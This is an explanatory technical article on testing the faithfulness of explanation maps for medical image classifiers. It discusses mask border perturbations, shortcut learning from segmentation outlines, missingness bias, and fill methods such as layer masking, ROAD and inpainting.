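When borders are displaced at random, one perturbed mask per image isn't enough. If a lesion's label flips for 3 out of 20 displaced outlines, a single draw would miss the problem 85% of the time. A small test set can also miss flips, since finding none in 100 images is still compatible with a true flip rate of about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level.

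### Was information lost, or was the input unfamiliar?

A classifier can fail on a tighter mask because the missing strip contained evidence that the rest of the image can't replace. It may also fail because it wasn't trained on masks that tight and responds badly to the new position of the edge, even though the remaining pixels contain enough evidence to classify the image.

Retraining helps show whether accuracy fell because the altered masks were unfamiliar or because they removed information needed for classification. Suppose accuracy is 88% with the original masks and 80% after a two-pixel erosion. If a new classifier trained and tested on eroded masks reaches 87%, most of the loss came from unfamiliar input. If it reaches only 81%, the removed strip probably contained needed information. Training another classifier on a random mixture of tighter and looser masks would show whether training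 can make predictions robust to border changes.

Two classifiers trained in the same way will disagree on some images because training involves chance. The experiment therefore also needs several copies trained with the original masks, so that the flip rate can be compared with the disagreement between those copies. The retrained classifier is also a different model. Its success shows that the information was available, but not how the original classifier reached its predictions, let alone that the original's explanation map was faithful.

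Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, provide a striking example of the difference that retraining can make. They prepared chest X-rays in five ways:

- the full image;
- everything except the lungs;
- everything except a rectangle around the lungs;
- only the lungs;
- only the rectangle around the lungs.

They trained separate networks on each of the five versions and tested them on all five. The networks classified images for five conditions, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and effusion (fluid around the lungs). After filtering, the dataset had 93,203 images, and a program drew the lung masks.

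The performance measure is the AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen image with the condition a higher score than one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For effusion, networks trained and tested on the same version of the images had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.93. But networks trained on full images had AUCs close to 0.5 or below it when tested on images showing only the lungs.

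The retrained networks' results suggest that the lungs do contain evidence of effusion, but that the full-image networks couldn't use it once everything around it had turned black. However, fluid hides part of the lung on an X-ray, so it may also change the outline that a segmentation program draws. A network trained on images of only the lungs could therefore have learned to recognise effusion partly from the shape of the mask.

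### Large dilations and small border shifts

Most of Sourget and colleagues' findings concern evidence far from the lungs. For all five conditions, networks trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs. Even networks trained on images with the whole rectangle around the lungs removed reached an AUC of at least 0.74. Simple models that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for effusion, so the remaining pixels seem to have contained more information than those three variables.

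Some of this evidence could be legitimate. The heart is still visible when only the lungs are missing, and effusion can extend beyond the lung mask. To check what a person could see, Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to label 75 images, three for each combination of condition and version. The images without lungs included 35 cases of the conditions, and the resident found 2. One of these was an enlarged heart, in an image that still showed the heart.

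This suggests that the networks used something that radiologists don't. But the result comes from one resident and a small set of images chosen by the networks' scores. The resident also found the full images difficult without knowing the direction of the X-ray, and a pattern the resident didn't see could still be medically meaningful.

On X-rays from another dataset, networks trained without the lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.63, which supports the suspicion that they had learned peculiarities of the original hospital's images. But the networks trained on only the lungs also did badly, scoring between 0.53 and 0.60, so evidence outside the lungs cannot explain all of the decline.

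The SHAP maps hint at some of what the networks used. For one patient with an enlarged heart, the map highlighted a pacemaker as well as the heart. Pacemakers are more common in people with heart disease, but they don't cause the heart to grow. For an image without lungs, the map highlighted areas at the edge of the picture, and Sourget and colleagues could see no reason for this.

They then enlarged the lung masks step by step and tested the networks trained on full images. When the networks were given only the area inside the mask, the AUC came close to its full-image level once the "dilation factor" reached 50. When they were given only the area outside, the largest drop in AUC for most conditions came at a factor of 100 or more, by which point the mask covered most of the image. For pneumonia, the AUC stayed above 0.5 until nothing was left outside the mask. The paper doesn't state the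 unit of the factor. If it is pixels, 50 is about a tenth of the images' 512-pixel width.

This is good evidence that the networks relied on things outside the lungs, but we can learn very little from it about what happens when two experts draw the edge of a lung slightly differently.

Large dilation steps could hide a sharp change in the prediction at small dilations, even if the curve through them looks smooth. A dilation of 50 brings the heart, the ribs and other structures into view, while a dilation of 2 mostly moves the black edge across the same tissue.

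The AUC can also miss flips. If a slightly tighter mask lowers every patient's score by the same amount, the order of the patients stays the same and so does the AUC. But every patient who was just above the decision threshold now gets a different label. The AUC also can't show whose prediction changed, because the curve combines all patients.

Conversely, a test with only small shifts could easily miss the pacemaker. A classifier's prediction might not change when the lung border moves by two pixels because the classifier doesn't use the lungs. Small and large perturbations therefore measure different things, and someone who wants to rely on an explanation map needs both.

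An earlier experiment used finer steps. In *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*, Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues (2024) studied a network that takes MRI scans and outlines the small brain lesions caused by multiple sclerosis. For each of 178 lesions, they set everything except the lesion to zero, then restored the surrounding tissue in 25 rounds of dilation, each adding about one millimetre.

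Without any surrounding tissue, the network didn't detect the lesions. It needed seven millimetres of tissue around them to detect them all, and its scores stopped rising at 12 to 15 millimetres. The lesions were small, at 90 to 120 cubic millimetres. If they were roughly spherical, a seven-millimetre margin gave the visible region about 40 times the volume of the lesion.

The scores varied most at three millimetres, where the network already detected some lesions with high confidence but did not yet detect others. The average score there would have described few lesions well. Spagnolo and colleagues used a segmentation network, which labels every voxel, so the distances may not apply to classifiers. They also didn't retrain it on isolated lesions. The network may have needed the surrounding tissue for comparison, or it may have failed only because its training images never included lesions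 in empty black space.

### Is the outline itself the evidence?

Moving a border reveals or hides pixels, but it also changes the mask's size and shape, which a classifier can use directly. For example, if doctors tend to draw looser outlines around malignant lesions, a classifier could predict the diagnosis from the amount of visible skin.

Sourget and colleagues found signs of this in a second experiment, on photographs of the back of the eye. The task was to detect glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. Doctors compare the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with that of the pale "cup" in its centre. The size of the disc alone doesn't indicate glaucoma.

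At first, the networks seemed to rely on the right part of the eye, the disc. They scored 0.78 when trained and tested on only the disc, 0.68 on full images, and 0.58 on images without the disc. Removing a rectangle around the disc lowered the score to 0.44.

Then they enlarged the disc masks for only one class, either healthy eyes or eyes with glaucoma. For the networks trained on only the disc, the AUC reached 1.0 at the smallest enlargement factor, 5, and stayed there up to 500. For the networks trained on images without the disc, the AUC rose as the glaucoma masks grew, up to a factor of 150.

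This test is informative because it enlarges the masks of only one class. If the masks of both classes had grown equally, all the scores might have risen together and left the AUC unchanged. An AUC of 1.0 means that every eye with glaucoma scored higher than every healthy one, so a slightly larger visible area affected the score more than anything inside the disc did.

The networks may have responded to the ring of retina that a larger mask reveals around the disc, so the test doesn't quite prove that they measured the disc's size. One way to check would be to stretch the disc to the larger size but fill the added ring with the same black as the background. Either way, the outline had far more influence than it should have.

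The SHAP maps could not have revealed this problem. They highlighted the optic disc, where an eye doctor would look, and the edges of the photograph, where the dataset's three cameras leave different marks. A network that uses the size of the disc and one that uses the cup-to-disc ratio could both produce a map with a bright disc. The map would correctly show where the evidence was, but a doctor could still be wrong about which measurement the network used.

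A more direct test is to remove the region's contents and keep only its silhouette. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) did nearly this with brain scans in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*. Skull-stripping is a common preparation step in which a program outlines the brain and blacks out everything else. The researchers suspected that networks were learning from the outline it creates.

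They used 990 scans from patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from healthy people of similar age and sex, all aligned to a standard brain. They prepared eight versions of each scan, four with the skull and four without. In each set of four, one version kept the original shades of grey and the other three turned every voxel white or black, depending on whether it was brighter than a threshold. The thresholds were 13.75%, 27.5% and 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter. For each version, they trained the same small network 30 times, with different divisions of the data and different starting weights. The table shows the average accuracy.

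| | Shades of grey | Black and white, 13.75% | Black and white, 27.5% | Black and white, 41.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With skull | 71% | about 63% | 73% | 78% |
| Skull-stripped | 82% | 78% | 80% | 82% |

Skull-stripping raised the accuracy by about ten percentage points. Thresholding the stripped scans to black and white then lowered it by at most four points, even though this destroyed the contrast between grey and white matter. At the lowest threshold, most of the brain is solid white, so the network receives little more than a silhouette, yet its accuracy was still 78%.

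This shows that a network can diagnose most of these patients from shape, but not that the network trained on ordinary grey scans did so. To check whether it did, Tinauer and colleagues compared explanation maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the network's output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn until every voxel has a score. For the stripped grey scans, the highest scores were mostly at the edge of the brain tissue.

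The maps for the skull-stripped black-and-white scans had correlations of 0.51 to 0.58 with the maps for the skull-stripped grey scans. For the scans with skulls, the correlations were only 0.08 to 0.23. The networks trained on skull-stripped scans therefore seem to have used similar regions whether or not the scans contained shades of grey.

That evidence is weaker than it first appears. In this method, a black voxel gets a score of zero, so all the maps for stripped scans agree outside the brain, which probably raises their correlations. When Tinauer and colleagues compared only the regions that held the top 10% of the relevance, the overlap between the grey and black-and-white versions was just 0.15 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison supports the idea that the networks used the outline, but they could also have used a good deal of other information.

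### Does the outline of a brain show real disease?

Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors already use brain volume, especially that of the hippocampus, to help with diagnosis. One could therefore argue that a network that recognises a shrunken brain from its outline is using a real symptom, which skull-stripping only makes easier to see.

This is a strong reply, and some of the results support it. Scans with the skull intact reached 78% at the highest threshold without a brain mask. Tinauer and colleagues report that networks at that threshold also used the hippocampus and the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces that grow as the brain shrinks. So anatomy alone seems able to produce much of the improvement. They acknowledge that volume is a well-established feature, but they object partly because the networks ignored finer changes in the tissue.

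However, the outline in a stripped scan depends on the stripping program as well as the patient's brain. If the program cuts more deeply into some brains than others, or behaves differently on scans from different machines, a network can learn those differences too. Real shrinkage would probably still be useful for prediction in other hospitals, but differences the program introduced in one set of scans might not be.

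Tinauer and colleagues tested the trained networks on scans from their own centre in Austria. The advantage of skull-stripping almost disappeared. Accuracy was 72.3% with the skull and 72.9% without it. For the two lower thresholds, accuracy fell to between 52% and 58%, with or without the skull. They also found that stripped brains from the two sources differed systematically in volume, although they had prepared all the scans in the same way.

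These results make it hard to argue that the networks had simply learned to recognise Alzheimer's disease from the shape of the brain. But the networks may still have learned something sound, because a network that had correctly learned to look for small brains would also fail if a new hospital's masks were all slightly too large. The Austrian patients and healthy volunteers also came from two separate studies, which could have introduced other differences.

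Moving the border of a brain mask slightly can change its volume noticeably. A ball with a radius of 70 millimetres has about the volume of a brain, and increasing that radius by one millimetre adds more than 4%. A real brain has a less regular surface, so the same change would add even more. To see how much this affects the prediction, a tester could grow and shrink every brain mask by one voxel and compare the resulting logit change with the usual difference between patients and healthy people. If the two are similar, a tiny error by the segmentation program could imitate or hide the disease.

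The tester could also apply one standard brain outline to every scan, since the scans are already aligned. The edge of the mask would then be the same for everyone, but the tissue inside would still show enlarged ventricles and other signs of shrinkage. If a retrained network still reached about 82%, the individual outlines weren't necessary for that result. If it fell to about 71%, the individual outlines probably caused the improvement. Masks from a second program would then help show whether those outlines reflected real shrinkage or the first program's mistakes, since real shrinkage should appear in both sets of masks and the mistakes usually wouldn't.

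Until someone does this, readers could reasonably interpret an explanation map that highlights the edge of the brain as a sign either of shrinkage or that the network relied on the skull-stripping program.

In some systems, there is no ambiguity because the classifier never receives the image. Yan and colleagues turned vessel masks from 45 photographs of the retina into 11 measurements, such as the width of the vessels in rings around the image, and gave only those to a classifier. When they introduced small errors into the masks, some of the measurements changed disproportionately. Adjusting how they calculated the measurements made five of them less sensitive to these errors.

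Drawing a three-pixel vessel one pixel too wide on each side increases its measured width by two thirds. A one-pixel gap barely affects Dice, but it can split one vessel into two and change any measurement that depends on how the vessels connect. For a classifier that uses these measurements, the perturbations should include gaps and missing branches as well as moved borders. The tester should record how much each measurement changes before looking at the prediction.

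## Removing a region without adding a false edge

A convolutional network needs a value at every position in the image, so a tester who removes a region must fill it with new pixel values. The network then responds to those values as well as to the loss of the original content.

Filling a hole can affect the prediction in three ways that have nothing to do with losing the region's content:

- The fill may be a colour that the network rarely met in training.
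- The cut may create a sharp edge that wasn't in the image.
- The shape of the hole may reveal what used to be there.

Filling a removed region with an unfamiliar colour or leaving a false edge around it tends to make the region look more important than it was, because either can change the prediction even if the region's content was irrelevant. If the filled area keeps the outline of the removed object, the region can look less important than it was, because the network may still recognise the object from its shape.

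### How a filter responds to a cut

Convolutional networks learn many filters that respond to edges. A very simple one is [−1, 1], which subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. On three pixels of even skin with a brightness of 120, it gives 0 and 0. If the tester blacks out the third pixel, the row becomes 120, 120, 0 and the filter gives

$$(-1)(120) + (1)(120) = 0, \qquad (-1)(120) + (1)(0) = -120$$

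The second output is a strong response to an edge that the cut created. Many networks discard negative values, but the mirror-image filter [1, −1] would give +120. If the tester instead fills the hole with the value of the nearest visible pixel, the row becomes 120, 120, 120 and both outputs are 0 again.

Suppose the third pixel belonged to a dark lesion and had a brightness of 60. The filter's response to the original image was −60, which reflects a real edge. Padding changes the response to 0, as removing the lesion should. Filling the pixel with black changes it to −120, so the tester has removed the inside of the lesion but doubled the strength of its outline.

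No single colour is neutral for every image. A medium grey of 115 would work well here, with a response of only −5, but on dark skin with a brightness of 40, the same grey gives +75 and black gives −40. It also helps to check whether filling a region with zeros makes it black. Many programs subtract the average colour of the training images before the first layer, and a zero inserted after that step is grey.

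### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how much a fill can distort a classifier's predictions. They removed squares of 16 by 16 pixels, step by step, from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. They painted the squares black for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and left them out altogether for a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches.

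Blacking out a random half of each image shifted ResNet-50's predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which looks a bit like an image covered in black squares. With a quarter of the image black, most predictions already had little to do with the original ones. Predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant squares were removed first, so lost content is unlikely to be the main cause. The transformer kept its predictions for much longer, and when they changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

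The bias also affects LIME, which scores regions by removing them in many combinations. Jain and colleagues made LIME explanations using eight colours to fill the removed regions, then compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed hardly more than random ones would.

A common test of faithfulness removes the top-ranked regions and counts how many predictions flip. On ResNet-50, the model's own LIME explanation flipped predictions at about the same rate as one made for a separately trained copy, one made for the transformer, and a random ranking, so the test could not distinguish a real explanation from a meaningless one. On the transformer, the model's own explanation clearly did best.

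The comparison changes both the network and the removal method, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to leaving out patches. Vision transformers also handle black squares fairly well. The transformer's results must agree across fill colours because no colour is used, so this agreement doesn't show that its explanations are right. However, the result for ResNet-50 doesn't depend on the comparison.

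The bias also affects newer networks. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found it in a vision transformer trained on brain scans. The model correctly detected a tumour, but predicted "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour in view. The shift towards "healthy" persisted when they avoided covering the central patches, where tumours are most likely.

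Like Jain and colleagues, they measure missingness bias from the shares of images that receive each class. If $P_c$ is the share predicted as class $c$ for intact images and $Q_c$ the share after random ablation, the bias is

$$D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_c Q_c \ln \frac{Q_c}{P_c}$$

Suppose a classifier labels half of the intact scans "tumour", but only 20% of the ablated ones. The bias is $0.2 \ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 \ln(0.8/0.5)$, or about 0.19. Flips in opposite directions can cancel out in this measure, as they can in accuracy, so the tester should record the flip rate too. Some shift towards "healthy" is correct if the ablation covers tumours.

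Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias by applying a linear correction, $Wz + b$, to the network's logits $z$. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction for an ablated image matches the original prediction for the intact one. This often worked better than retraining the network, and it takes far less compute. The correction's success shows that much of the bias is a fairly simple shift in the outputs.

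But the correction could also hide real effects. Its target is the original prediction even when the ablation has covered the tumour, so it may push the output back towards "tumour" when the evidence has gone. That would seriously mislead someone who wants to know whether the classifier used the tumour.

### Leaving patches out of a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its layers pass information between tokens and don't need every patch to be present, so a tester can delete the tokens of the unwanted region and keep the others with their original positions. Because this method uses no fill, it adds no unfamiliar colour or false edge.

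*LibraGrad* (2024) gives two further reasons to prefer this to painting patches black. Painting a patch black changes little if the patch was already mostly black. The network may also use a patch's token to store information unrelated to the patch, and it can still do so after the patch is painted black.

*Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues, 2026) shows that deleting a patch's token can also change the prediction even when nothing in that part of the picture mattered. Many transformers develop a few "sink" tokens with unusually large values, which hold information about the whole image. Most recent models have extra tokens for this purpose that don't belong to any patch. SigLIP 2 doesn't, so its sinks form on ordinary patches, often in the background. Deleting one of those patches also removes the information about the whole image that its token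 holds.

Wyatt and colleagues tested eight transformers by keeping random blocks that made up about 10% of the patches. They ranked the patches by estimated importance at four depths in each network and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation was between 0.75 and 0.91 for seven of the models but 0.28 for SigLIP 2. Protecting SigLIP 2's five largest tokens reduced the importance assigned to areas outside the object by up to 62%. When they deleted the extra tokens of DINOv3, one of the seven stable models, its predictions collapsed.

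So Jain and colleagues' remedy still seems sound for most current transformers, provided that the tester keeps the sinks. Deleting tokens is probably riskiest partway through the network. Sinks seem to form around the sixth layer, so tokens deleted before the first layer don't yet hold the information that sinks hold.

Token dropping is also a poor tool for studying small border changes, because it removes whole patches. *SpurLens* (2025) applied it to Qwen2-VL, a model that takes images and text as input and merges neighbouring tokens in groups of four. This made the smallest removable block 28 by 28 pixels, and the method removed every block the mask touched. Moving a straight border by two pixels would therefore either change nothing or remove another strip 28 pixels wide.

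### Layer masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed something similar for convolutional networks. Their method, layer masking, passes both the image and a mask through the network. The mask has ones where the image is visible and zeros where the tester has removed it. At each convolutional layer, the method takes four steps:

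1. Set everything outside the visible area to zero.
2. Pad the hole from its edge inwards. Each hidden cell next to the visible area gets the average of its visible neighbours, and this repeats until the padding is at least as wide as the layer's filter.
3. Apply the filter to the padded input.
4. Update the mask. An output cell counts as visible if at least one of the cells that the filter covered was visible.

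The next layer repeats the process from step 1 with the new mask. Layers that treat each cell separately don't change the mask. Near the end, where the network averages each feature map over the whole image, the method divides each average by the visible share of the area so that a large hole doesn't make all the values smaller.

The padding prevents the false edge in the [−1, 1] example. Without it, Balasubramanian and Feizi saw bright lines in ResNet-50's early feature maps along the border of the hole.

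Where a filter straddles the border, its output depends partly on the padding. The method keeps these outputs because discarding them would shrink the visible area at every layer. With three-by-three filters, a visible strip 16 cells wide would lose a cell on each side per layer and vanish after eight layers. The padding comes only from visible pixels, so nothing from the removed region gets through.

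This choice has a drawback for narrow holes, because the visible area now grows at each layer. ResNet-50's first filter is seven pixels wide, so it always covers at least one visible pixel when the removed strip is six pixels wide or less. After that layer the strip counts as visible, so the network in effect processes a smooth local fill instead of ignoring the strip. That may still be a reasonable way to remove a thin strip.

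With layer masking, ResNet-50 kept an accuracy above 70% on ImageNet when randomly chosen 16-pixel squares covering half of the image were removed. The table shows accuracy averaged over all amounts of removal, from none of the image to all of it.

| Squares removed | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| In random order | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Most relevant first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
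| Least relevant first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |

A fill that hid nothing would give the highest accuracy, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that a fill works well. The order of the rows is more informative. With black or grey fills, removing random squares reduced accuracy more than removing the most relevant ones, the opposite of what should happen if lost content were the main cause. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that relevant squares tend to lie together, while scattered squares look like a maze. With layer masking, removing the most relevant squares reduced accuracy the most, as expected.

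Masking scattered pixels also adds false edges. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), masking random pixels initially lowered the class score faster than masking the pixels that explanation methods had selected.

Layer masking also improved LIME by helping it find squares that mattered more to the classifier. On 512 images divided into squares, accuracy fell to 0.334 after the 20 top-ranked squares were greyed out when LIME had used layer masking, compared with 0.609 when it had used grey and 0.701 when it had used black.

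### What the shape of a hole can reveal

Blacking out a pair of sunglasses in an image leaves a black shape that still looks like sunglasses. To measure how much this shape helps a network classify the image, Balasubramanian and Feizi covered the object in each image with a mask that followed its outline and measured accuracy. They then cut the mask into quarters, moved each quarter to the opposite corner and measured accuracy again. The rearranged mask covers the same amount of the image but no longer has a meaningful shape.

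With layer masking, ResNet-50 had the lowest accuracy under the intact masks and the highest under the broken ones. With a black or grey fill, it did better than it should have on objects with a distinctive outline, such as sunglasses and obelisks. The fill colour also caused some errors, and the network often predicted "black grouse" when a prairie grouse was blacked out.

The low accuracy under intact masks is good evidence that layer masking hides shape better. The gap between the two conditions is harder to interpret because breaking the mask uncovers parts of the object. A method that makes better use of visible pixels would therefore show a larger gap even if it didn't hide shape any better.

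Training on images with grey patches didn't solve the problem. A ResNet-50 trained this way performed well on images with large grey areas, but it still seemed to use their outlines to recognise classes such as sunglasses.

### Why retraining doesn't remove the leak

Retraining can separate lost information from unfamiliar input, so it looks like a remedy for missingness bias. The ROAR (remove and retrain) procedure takes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest out of every image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy drops sharply, the pixels must have been important.

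Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, show what goes wrong. Their argument uses mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which is the amount by which knowing $B$ reduces one's uncertainty about $A$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the image after removal and filling. Then

$$I(C; x') = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

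- $I(C; x')$ is everything the filled image reveals about the class. It limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach, so it determines the result of the test.
- $I(C; x' \mid M)$ is what the filled image reveals to someone who already knows the mask. This is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure.
- $I(C; M)$ is what the mask reveals on its own.
- $I(C; M \mid x')$ is what the mask would add for someone who already has the filled image. Rong and colleagues call it the mitigator, because it offsets the mask's contribution.

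They give the example of a task in which the class is whether an object is on the left or the right. Both classes are equally likely, the background is the same everywhere, and a perfect explanation marks the whole object. With the object blacked out, the remaining pixels give no information about the class beyond what the mask gives, so $I(C; x' \mid M) = 0$. The mask's position reveals the class, so $I(C; M) = 1$ bit. The mask is visible in the filled image, so knowing it separately adds no information and the mitigator is 0. The filled image therefore contains $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ bit of information about the class, which is enough for perfect accuracy.

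A retrained network would learn to use the hole to classify every image correctly. The test would then wrongly indicate that the explanation had missed the important pixels, when it had marked all of them. Retraining makes the leak worse in this case, because the original network might not have learned to associate a blacked-out hole with a class.

If the tester could fill the hole so well that nobody could find it, the filled image would reveal nothing about the class. The mitigator would rise to 1 bit, and the total would be $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$, which is correct.

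The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network only on masks derived from explanation maps for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. The near-silhouettes of brains in the work of Tinauer and colleagues suggest that outlines drawn around a region of interest could leak in the same way.

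The equation is an identity, so it also holds for newer networks, although the size of each term depends on the images, the masks and the fill. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid the leak by making the mask independent of the class, so that $I(C; M) = 0$. They fine-tune the network on images, half of which have one randomly chosen patch deleted, and then test it by deleting one patch at a time.

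The ResNet-50 was 76.1% accurate before fine-tuning and 76.9% accurate after. Deleting the single most damaging patch lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points before fine-tuning and 23 after. About a third of the original drop may therefore have occurred because the deleted patch looked unfamiliar to the network, though the network may also have learned to use other evidence during fine-tuning.

The method works only for patches on a fixed grid. Hesse and colleagues warn that masks following the image's content can leak information, and a lesion outline is such a mask.

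### Filling the hole with plausible pixels

Rong and colleagues propose an alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), that makes the removed region harder to detect. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each of the four direct neighbours by 1/6 and each diagonal one by 1/12. For example, if one direct neighbour has a value of 90 and the other seven have 120, the pixel becomes $(90 + 3 \times 120)/6 + (4 \times 120)/12 = 115$.

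When a missing pixel's neighbours are also missing, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to detect pixels that are exact averages of their neighbours.

To see whether this made evaluations more reliable, Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first. With a fixed fill, the correlation between the two rankings was about zero. With the noisy linear fill, the correlation was 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Retraining hardly changed the rankings with this fill, so they recommend skipping it, which cut computing time by about 99%.

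This is a big improvement, but scattered pixels are much easier to fill convincingly than one large hole. The noisy linear fill would replace a whole lesion with a smooth patch without pores or hairs. If the mask missed some pigment around the lesion's rim, the fill would spread that colour into the hole.

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, also worry that interpolation can preserve information about the class. They compared a zero fill and a version of ROAD with their own method, which replaces pixels with values from an adversarial copy of the image. On images, Grad-CAM scored best with both older fills, but a different method scored best with the adversarial fill. The best-scoring method also changed with the fill in tests on sound and brain signals.

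They ranked explanation methods in both removal orders, as Rong and colleagues had done. The adversarial fill gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 settings, but for images it did so in only 5 of 9, and interpolation did in the other 4. An adversarial copy looks almost the same as the original, so this fill doesn't really remove a lesion but tests whether small changes there can mislead the network. ROAD therefore remains a reasonable choice for scattered pixels, but its rankings of explanation methods are not final.

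Simpler fills can leave even more information about the removed object in the image. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred the bird in 1,000 photographs, a classifier still named the right species for 26.4% of them, compared with 13.3% when they greyed the bird out. Some of this accuracy may come from the background or the bird's outline, but the blurred colours seem to have helped, since accuracy was higher with blur. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that LIME's default fill, the average colour of each superpixel, also hides less than using one colour for every removed superpixel, especially when the superpixels are small.

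Inpainting uses a second network to fill the removed region with plausible content. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) used it for explanation maps because simpler fills look so unlike natural images. In Agarwal and Nguyen's test, inpainting removed substantially more evidence of the bird than blurring the region or filling it with grey.

Inpainting doesn't always produce a realistic fill, however. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) used a standard distance to measure how far LIME's altered images were from real photographs. Images filled by an older inpainting network were farther from real photographs (56.5) than those filled with average colours (30.5). LaMa, a newer network, scored 6.7.

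But better inpainting can restore the object it was meant to remove if the mask leaves part of that object visible. In one photograph, the mask covered three rose hips but missed a few pixels around their edges. From these pixels, LaMa painted realistic rose hips back in, and the classifier's confidence stayed high. When Lindl and colleagues expanded the mask by eight pixels, LaMa painted realistic background instead, and the confidence dropped sharply.

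Growing the mask by eight pixels on every side of a round lesion with a radius of 20 pixels nearly doubles the masked area, so the ablation also removes a good deal of healthy skin. To limit this, a tester could grow the mask a pixel or two at a time, check the filled image after each step, and stop once the lesion no longer reappears in it.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills removed regions with a modern image generator, but never removes more than half of the image because the generator often adds another object when the hole is larger. The generator also fills isolated pixels poorly, so the method works with patches.

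### False edges in mask-based explanations

Some explanation methods, such as RelEx, search for a small set of pixels that is enough to preserve the prediction. If filling the other pixels with grey creates an edge that the network associates with the class, the search may find that edge instead of the original evidence.

Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, show this happening with a photograph of a barn. An unrestricted mask drew an artificial barn out of edges that weren't in the photograph. To measure such artefacts, they propose a hallucination score:

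$$HS = \frac{\text{edge pixels in the explanation but not in the image}}{\text{edge pixels in the image}}$$

If an image has 1,000 edge pixels and its explanation contains 200 new ones, the score would be 0.2. On 500 ImageNet images, unrestricted masks scored extremely high. Masks required to be very smooth scored almost zero, but they can't separate fine details from their surroundings.

Kolek and colleagues therefore split the image into shearlets, which are small wave-like components with different positions, sizes and directions. They then search for a mask that keeps only the few components needed to preserve the prediction. They prove that this masking can't create new edges in an idealised continuous image, and it created few in real images.

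The score counts edges without measuring their strength. In the lesion example, black paint changed the filter's response at the border from −60 to −120. If an edge detector had already found the border in the original image, the score would be zero, even though the paint had doubled the border's contrast.

Smooth masks aren't completely safe either. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues started with a photograph of a bird that the network gave almost no chance of being a frog. They ran a search that favoured smooth masks to choose which of the bird's pixels to keep, and greyed out the rest. The probability of "frog" then averaged about 0.71 over different numbers of visible pixels.

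One suggested check is to use the method to explain a class that the network rejected. If it succeeds, as RelEx did for all ten classes, its mask for the predicted class is weaker evidence of what the network relied on.

### Choosing a fill

| Fill | What it avoids | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Leaving the region's original colours visible | Strong false edges on light images, an obvious outline, little effect on dark content |
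| Grey | Extreme values, and strong edges where the image is of medium brightness | An unfamiliar flat area with an obvious outline |
| Blur | Sharp edges and unfamiliar colours | Leaving the region's colours and rough shape |
| Sampled pixels | A single unnatural colour | Noise when sampling pixels one by one, foreign objects when copying from another image |
| Noisy linear fill (ROAD) | Sharp edges and easily detected holes | Smooth patches in large holes, colours spreading in from the rim |
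| Inpainting | Visible cuts and unnatural textures | Restoring the object or adding a new one |
| Token dropping | Any fill colour or false edge | Removing whole patches or sink tokens; works only for transformers |
| Layer masking | Any fixed fill colour and most false edges | Smoothing over narrow holes; needs access to the network's layers |

The sampled pixels in the table can come from the same image or a different one. *IBO* (2024), a study of tissue images, describes drawing each value from the image's own range of colours, which preserves the overall colour balance but not the texture. Gupta and colleagues copy pixels from a random training image when they search for masks. Repeating this with many images makes it less likely that a single image determines the result.

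For a single region such as a lesion, layer masking or token dropping is a good starting point if the tester has access to the network's internals. Inpainting is the best alternative for a tester who can only submit images and read the outputs, as long as they inspect the filled-in area.

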